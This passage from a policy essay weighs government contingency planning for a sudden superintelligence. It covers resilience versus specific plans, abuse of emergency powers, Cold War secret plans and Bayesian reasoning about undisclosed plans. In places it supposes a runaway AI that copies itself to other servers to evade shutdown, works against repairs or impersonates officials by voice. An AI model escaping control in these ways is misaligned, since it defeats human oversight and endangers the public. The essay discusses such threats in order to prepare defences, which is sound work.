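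The paper warns that these numbers are illustrative. The raters had to guess how well a capability would work if no government had used it. Another team might choose different scenarios, and the paper's scenarios fit the British government's Take-Off world better than its Slow Burn. A full set of ratings would take thousands of expert judgements. The method also does not specify when to put a plan into effect, so somebody else would have to set the threshold that Somani's team found missing.

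Two of the paper's proposals cost little and do not depend on exact scores. Governments could choose a lead institution now for each type of crisis and check whether they have working contacts with laboratories, cloud companies and allied regulators.

### Specific plans or general resilience

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that a crisis will probably determine AI policy, whatever strategy leaders prefer beforehand. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope for stable relations with Moscow. In both cases, officials could see the underlying dangers but had mostly failed to plan for the most difficult form they might take. Chorev and Predd therefore want leaders to prepare for AI crises whether or not they expect rapid progress.

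These examples show that events can overturn a government's priorities, but they don't show that a contingency plan would have led to better decisions. In 2004, a planning exercise called Hurricane Pam simulated a storm flooding New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city the next year, and the response was still disastrous. Officials had chosen almost exactly the right scenario but had not finished the plans or put enough buses and supplies in place. A plan for superintelligence could also fail if it were left unfinished or lacked the resources to carry it out.

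*You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, urges people who work on AI policy to prepare for a moment when it suddenly becomes the world's most important issue. According to a note at the top, some readers found planning based on an earlier version very helpful during one AI incident, the Hugging Face attack. The note doesn't identify the readers or explain what they did differently, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that such planning helps.

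The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against preparing around superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should reduce uncertainty about AI and make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish writes that Kapoor expects AI's effects to unfold over decades, not months, and rejects the whole framework of superintelligence. Narayanan writes of preparedness for catastrophes, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, "We have work to do but we're on track."

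Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. They explain that its harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For example, if a government let only a few approved companies build advanced AI, those companies might become richer and more powerful while the expected emergency never came.

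This is a good argument against expensive or restrictive measures, but a weak one against a contingency plan that officials would use only in a crisis. Deciding who would call a cloud company in an overnight emergency does not slow AI research or increase inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor could support that as part of resilience. They and the advocates of planning would disagree more sharply about steps that take effect before any crisis, such as licences for powerful models.

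The probability of a crisis also matters much more for some preparations than for others. Suppose an AI crisis would cost a country a trillion dollars. A contact list that cost $1 million and reduced the damage by 1% would pay for itself even if the chance of a crisis were only one in 10,000, so people whose estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a hundred could still agree that the list is worth having. A $10 billion backup communications network that reduced the damage by 10% would pay for itself only if the chance were at least one in ten, or if the network were also useful in floods and wars.

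*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another LessWrong essay, accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right but rejects their reasoning. It objects that they go from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI resembles past technologies. The objection matters for emergency planning because, even if hospitals and factories took decades to adopt AI, a single laboratory could build a dangerous system much sooner, and officials would have to respond before most of the economy had changed.

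Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a different case for resilience. He thinks researchers have paid too much attention to extreme futures of abundance or extinction and too little to frequent, medium-sized accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. AI agents that act quickly inside such systems could cause a steady series of failures costing millions to billions of dollars. A country that adopted AI later but handled these failures better might eventually gain more from it than the first country to adopt it.

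Jackson gives governments a reason to invest in resilience even if they care only about economic competition, and the incidents of 2026 fit his account well. But the futures he describes are also hypothetical, and frequent small accidents do not rule out a very large one. Preparing for accidents would not be enough if a system deliberately worked against the repairs, so someone would still have to plan for an adversary.

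In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux argues that people might hand over decisions to AI gradually, because it is convenient, and never notice a clear moment when they lost control. A plan that waits for a sudden event would then never be used. Governments could partly address this with regular checks, such as testing every year whether a hospital or power company could still run without its AI systems. These checks would also be useful after a sudden shutdown.

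Gruetzemacher argues that resilience makes a specific plan more usable, because leaders can order a large shutdown with less fear of killing people if their country has reserves of food and medicine and can run essential services without computers. He also thinks resilience is easier to achieve politically than a pause in AI development. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* offers some support for this view. In early 2025, RAND asked 24 American experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts were doubtful about most of the measures, and became more so with each round. The study concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely soon, although this was before the incidents of 2026 changed the politics.

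The two sides would therefore agree on many preparations. The main exception is the means to contain an AI system by acting on models, computing power or infrastructure. In the Arcadia Impact pilot, only these capabilities were needed for existential scenarios but not for less extreme catastrophes. A government that considered existential scenarios impossible could reasonably leave these capabilities out. A government that gave such scenarios even a small chance would have reason, given Vermeer's doubts about last-resort tools, to develop ways of containing a system before it had spread.

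### Alarmed rivals and emergency powers

Preparations can frighten other countries. In Able Archer, a 1983 exercise, NATO rehearsed the steps leading to the use of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials may have feared it was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how seriously Moscow took that possibility. China might similarly see an American exercise on a sudden superintelligence as evidence that the United States expected to build one first, or planned to sabotage a Chinese project.

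How alarming a plan looks depends on what is in it. Beijing has little to fear from a plan to switch off escaped models in American data centres, and might want to copy it. A plan to attack foreign data centres would be much more alarming. But the hacking skills needed to remove a rogue AI from computers abroad would also be useful for sabotage, so other countries might not believe a government that calls its preparations defensive.

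*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win a race or slow it down. The strategy includes a more resilient AI industry, which threatens nobody, but also ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, which a rival could find alarming.

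Openness would help with the less sensitive parts. Mengesha and colleagues note that governments could share a library of scenarios with allies because it describes threats without revealing intelligence. The same might be true of sharing it with China. Officials from both countries could discuss how they would respond to a runaway model without disclosing how advanced their own models were. Having no plan would not reassure a rival either, since a surprised government is more likely to improvise something the rival misreads.

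A president with a plan for an AI emergency might abuse it by declaring one to take over a company, silence critics or keep control of a powerful system. Emergency powers also tend to last. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. A plan for superintelligence might be especially tempting to abuse because outsiders would find it hard to check whether the emergency was real.

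Some of the researchers' own proposals would increase this risk. Wasil and colleagues think the government would probably nationalise AI development after a runaway increase in capability. They also describe how a company's leaders could use an AI system to overpower the government, but public ownership would transfer control of the system to officials, who would face the same temptation to seize power.

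In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that frontier AI poses real security risks but worries that the response could give control of it to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants to divide authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies. In an AI emergency, that might mean the president could order a shutdown at once but would need Congress to extend it after a few days, while independent specialists examined the evidence. Britain's temporary emergency regulations already work partly this way.

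Such limits are easier to agree on before a crisis, but that is a reason to plan ahead only if legislators take part. If the executive wrote the plan alone and kept it secret, it could give itself broad powers in advance, and Congress might first learn of them when the president used them.

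## What secrecy may hide, and what silence shows

The lack of a public plan for a sudden superintelligence is fairly strong evidence that the United States and Britain have no complete civil plan. It is much weaker evidence that they have no military plan, because a few dozen people could write one and keep it secret. Governments have hidden such plans for decades, and in 2026 the White House refused to publish an AI document that it had reportedly described as unclassified.

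### Secret plans of the Cold War

In the late 1950s the US government began building a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. Local people noticed a huge hole and a lot of concrete, but the bunker's purpose stayed officially secret until The Washington Post revealed it in May 1992. Caretakers posing as television repairmen maintained it for three decades. A government can therefore hide even a large and expensive preparation if few outsiders have to do anything before it is needed.

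The secrecy also made the bunker less useful. Only a few congressional leaders knew about it at any one time, so most of the people it was meant to shelter could not have planned to go there. The journey from Washington took several hours, but Soviet missiles could have arrived in about half an hour.

The US nuclear war plan is secret in a different way. The government wants rivals to know it exists, because a plan they had never heard of could not deter them, but it classifies the targets and timing, which hides them from critics as well as spies. The first integrated version took effect in 1961 and called for massive strikes on China along with the Soviet Union, even if China had stayed out of the war. Few people could object because few had read it. A secret plan for superintelligence could contain an equally bad assumption, for example that a certain type of cyberattack must come from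 Beijing.

Presidential emergency action documents are probably the closest precedent for an unpublished AI plan. They are draft orders for a president to sign in a catastrophe, and they originated under President Dwight Eisenhower as preparation for nuclear war. According to the Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022), there were 56 by 2008, and none had ever leaked. The Center, a law and policy institute, obtained more than 500 pages about reviews of the documents under President George W. Bush, whose presidential library withheld another 6,000.

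The Center inferred some of the contents from fragments. According to a June 2008 memo, lawyers were still revising one document "in light of recent Supreme Court opinion". The Court had just ruled that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay could challenge their detention, so the document probably dealt with suspending that right. Other archives contain even less detail. A list of withheld papers from the George W. Bush Library (2022) describes items only as "Draft Executive Order" or "Draft Comments". The Clinton Library's *Presidential Emergency Action Directives* (2025) lists files processed for a request about these documents, including one on legal authorities for Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. If a White House lawyer opened a similar file on AI today, the public might not see its title until around 2050.

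Some of these documents might be useful against a runaway AI. Bush's officials reviewed at least one draft for using Section 706 of the Communications Act, the wartime power over communications that comes closest to an off switch, and apparently added three more. If the drafts still exist, a president who proclaimed a threat of war could within minutes sign an order to shut down networks. But engineers would still need to know which links to cut, and the drafts that the Center describes are at least 18 years old. William Arkin, an expert on the documents, noticed that the released pages dealt mainly with civil agencies, and suggested that officials had discussed the military's part at a higher level of classification.

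These precedents probably understate how well governments keep secrets, because historians can study only the secrets that came out.

### The plan for zombies

Even a detailed military plan may not be a serious preparation. CONPLAN 8888, a 2011 plan for fighting zombies, has the format of a real contingency plan. Junior officers wrote it while learning the Pentagon's formal planning process, according to the Hoover Institution's *CONPLAN 8888 (Counter-Zombie Dominance)* (2011). The imaginary enemy let them practise without using classified information.

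The document was unclassified, but few people knew of it until Foreign Policy magazine reported on it in May 2014. The Washington Times (2014) then wrote that the Pentagon had a plan for "just about everything", including a zombie apocalypse. The Defense Department replied that the document was "not a U.S. Strategic Command plan", according to NBC Connecticut.

CONPLAN 8888 would do well on some of the five questions, since it names a scenario and sets out a response. But it was a classroom exercise, and no commander was responsible for having forces ready to carry it out. Military students may already have written something similar about superintelligence. To tell whether such a document was a real plan, a reader would need to know whether a senior officer had approved it and whether any unit had trained for its part. The word "superintelligence" in the title would not help, because the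 government now calls all AI "super intelligence", a name that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

### Which plans leave traces

A plan is easier to hide if fewer people have to know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has an independent 1% chance of revealing the plan, deliberately or by accident. With 50 insiders, it would stay secret about 60% of the time, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.6. With 230 insiders, it would stay secret only about 10% of the time. In reality, the chance varies widely from person to person, and an intelligence officer is probably less likely to talk than an employee of a cloud company.

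A plan to sabotage a foreign data centre might involve only 50 people until somebody ordered the attack. A civil response to superintelligence would need AI laboratories, cloud companies, power utilities, local emergency managers and allied governments, so 230 people would barely provide one contact for each important organisation. The table lists traces that such preparations might leave.

| Trace | Example | What outsiders could learn |
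|---|---|---|
| Statute | The 2026 defence law's section on a Pentagon committee for advanced AI | The committee's duties and deadline |
| Budget | The yearly total for US intelligence agencies | The total, but few of the programmes it pays for |
| Job notice | An imagined advertisement for engineers who can isolate a data centre at night | An agency wants the skill, though perhaps for ordinary cyberattacks |
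| Exercise | Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016 | At first only that it had happened; the government published the report in 2020 |
| Legal opinion | A draft order on AI security from May 2026 | Officials had discussed legal authority with government lawyers |
| Instruction to a company | The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 | Two models had stopped working |
| Advice to the public | Britain's *Protect and Survive* booklet on nuclear attack | The full advice, in 1980, although officials had meant to hold it back until a crisis |

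The order to Anthropic is the best recent example of a government action that nobody could have hidden. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department gave no details of its security concern at the time, but people around the world could see that the models were gone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

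This is also the closest the US government is publicly known to have come to an emergency shutdown of an AI model. It acted much faster than the published plans would suggest, using a power designed to control exports. So the lack of a published plan does not prove that officials cannot act. But the order only cut off users, and would not have removed an escaped copy of the model from someone else's servers.

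### A White House document that outsiders cannot read

Executive Order 14409 called for a framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework is a useful test of secrecy because the White House told some companies about it but not the public. On 3 August the White House told reporters that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, participants or legal basis. It reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified. This account comes from *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by a lawyer at Protect Democracy, which sued for the text. She relied on press reports for what the White House said, so her statement is hearsay on that point.

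Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reported the next day that only participating companies would receive the details. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that a White House spokesperson, asked about the secrecy, said the government would not necessarily share material widely just because it was unclassified. An unclassified crisis plan might therefore also be missing from the public record.

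In response to the lawsuit, the government on 30 October identified 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI laboratories, nearly all emails, naming the partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government now argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with its reported statement in August, though officials may have classified the text later. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

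Seven pages could describe how the government chooses and tests a model, and perhaps whom to call if a test goes badly. They are unlikely to contain a full plan for responding to an escaped superintelligence, although they might refer to a longer document.

The public learned of the framework's completion three days after the date on it. This is only weak evidence that a plan shared with companies is hard to conceal, because the president had ordered the framework publicly and the White House announced its completion.

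A request for a classified military plan might reveal even less. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *ONCD 2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) notes that agencies may sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. Such an answer from the Pentagon about a superintelligence plan would be almost no evidence of whether one exists, since officials could give it in either case.

### How far silence should lower an estimate

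Bayes' rule is a way to update a probability given new evidence. Here the evidence is silence, meaning that people have looked for traces of a plan and found none. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose 100 of 200 countries have a secret military plan for superintelligence, and such a plan leaves no trace 60% of the time. An outsider would then find no trace in 160 countries, of which 60 have a plan and 100 don't. Finding no trace in a country would therefore lower the chance that it has a plan from 50% to 37.5% (60 of 160).

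Now suppose the plans are for a civil response involving the whole of government, and only 10% of such plans leave no trace. Ten countries with plans are silent, along with the same 100 without. A silent country then has a 10 in 110 chance of having a plan, or about 9%. As a formula, where *p* is the starting probability and *s* is the chance that an existing plan leaves no trace:

Probability of a plan after silence = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + 1 − *p*)

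For the military plan, this is (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. For the civil plan, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.09. The next table shows how the result changes with the two assumptions.

| Chance that an existing plan leaves no trace | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 60% | 13% | 37.5% | 71% |
| 30% | 7% | 23% | 55% |
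| 10% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

The starting figure of 50% is only a convenience. It might reasonably be higher, because the armed forces habitually plan for unlikely wars, or lower, because the subject is new. Someone who starts out nearly certain that the Pentagon plans for everything will still think a secret military plan is likely after hearing nothing about one. But hearing nothing about a civil plan should make even that person much less confident that one exists.

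The calculation assumes that people who look for traces find them. If they missed half of the traces, a civil plan would go unnoticed 55% of the time (the 10% of cases that leave no trace, plus half of the other 90%), and the estimate would fall only to about 35%. This matters most for China, where the press is less free and companies have more reason to keep the government's secrets. Finding no Chinese civil plan should therefore count as weaker evidence than finding no American one.

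An ambiguous clue can raise the estimate again. NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum on AI and national security, ordered a classified annex. If such an annex were twice as likely with a military plan as without one, the odds of a plan would double from 3:5 to 6:5, raising the probability from 37.5% to about 55%. But classified annexes to national security memoranda are common, so this one is probably much weaker evidence than that.

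### What officials have said

Published orders confirm that the US government does classified work on frontier AI. Executive Order 14409 set up classified tests of models' cyber skills, and NSPM-11 has a classified annex. Neither text says that this work includes a plan for a sudden superintelligence.

Jay Clayton is probably as likely as anyone to know of such a plan, because he is Director of National Intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September he told CNBC that AI was a "national security issue" and argued against a pause. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) quotes him later telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". These remarks are about competition and do not mention a contingency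 plan. But Clayton could not reveal a classified plan in an interview, so his silence is very weak evidence that none exists.

Beall, the former Pentagon official, can speak more freely, but he must still protect secrets he learned in office. In his 2025 talk he urged the government to write contingency plans, but he didn't say whether it already had any. It would be a little odd for him to campaign for plans he knew existed, though others could have written them after he left. He also claimed that legislators, people in the industry and members of two administrations had told him it was too late to stop the race to AGI. That is hearsay about unnamed people, and officials who thought the race couldn't be stopped might have more reason to plan for its outcome.

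Reporters sometimes learn about sensitive military AI projects from unnamed officials. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays an MIT Technology Review report that cited one such defence official. The plan was meant to improve AI for the armed forces, not to respond to a dangerous system, but the report is still some evidence that secrets are harder to keep once private companies are involved.

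### A plan that few people have read

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a superintelligence plan secret. A rival could use the details to find weaknesses in American networks, and the AI system itself might read anything published on the internet. If a plan listed the data centres that officials would disconnect first, a runaway model could copy itself elsewhere before they started.

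But secrecy would cause problems if outsiders had to carry out the plan. For example, officials might have a sealed order telling a cloud company to shut down 400 accounts. An engineer there who had never heard of the order might get a call at three in the morning from somebody claiming to be from the White House. Knowing that AI can imitate a voice, the engineer couldn't tell whether the caller was an official, a criminal or the runaway system itself. Checking could take hours unless the government and the company had already agreed on a telephone number and a way to prove who was calling.

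A Cold War warning system called CRITIC suggests how to combine secrecy with preparation, because its messages were secret but the people who might need to send one knew how. The United States set it up in the late 1950s to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a declassified report that CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year. By 1979, any government official could write a message, and the National Security Agency would send it to all the recipients at once, ahead of less urgent traffic.

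Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar channel for a government-run AGI project, so that engineers who found a dangerous capability could alert its leaders immediately. She also wants a special division to plan for a rival's AGI, stolen model weights, military threats and an attempt by insiders to seize power. The division could keep these plans secret at first, because the project would control the computers. If a model escaped, the division would need help from companies that had never seen the plans.

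Legislators and allies would have the same problem. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups argued that Congress needs the White House framework to write good laws on frontier AI. Axios similarly wrote that allied governments were left guessing how the framework would work. If a model escaped to servers in Frankfurt or Tokyo, officials there would need to know whom to call in Washington and what the Americans would ask them to do. U.S. officials could tell them this in advance without revealing how they test models or which networks they would cut off first.
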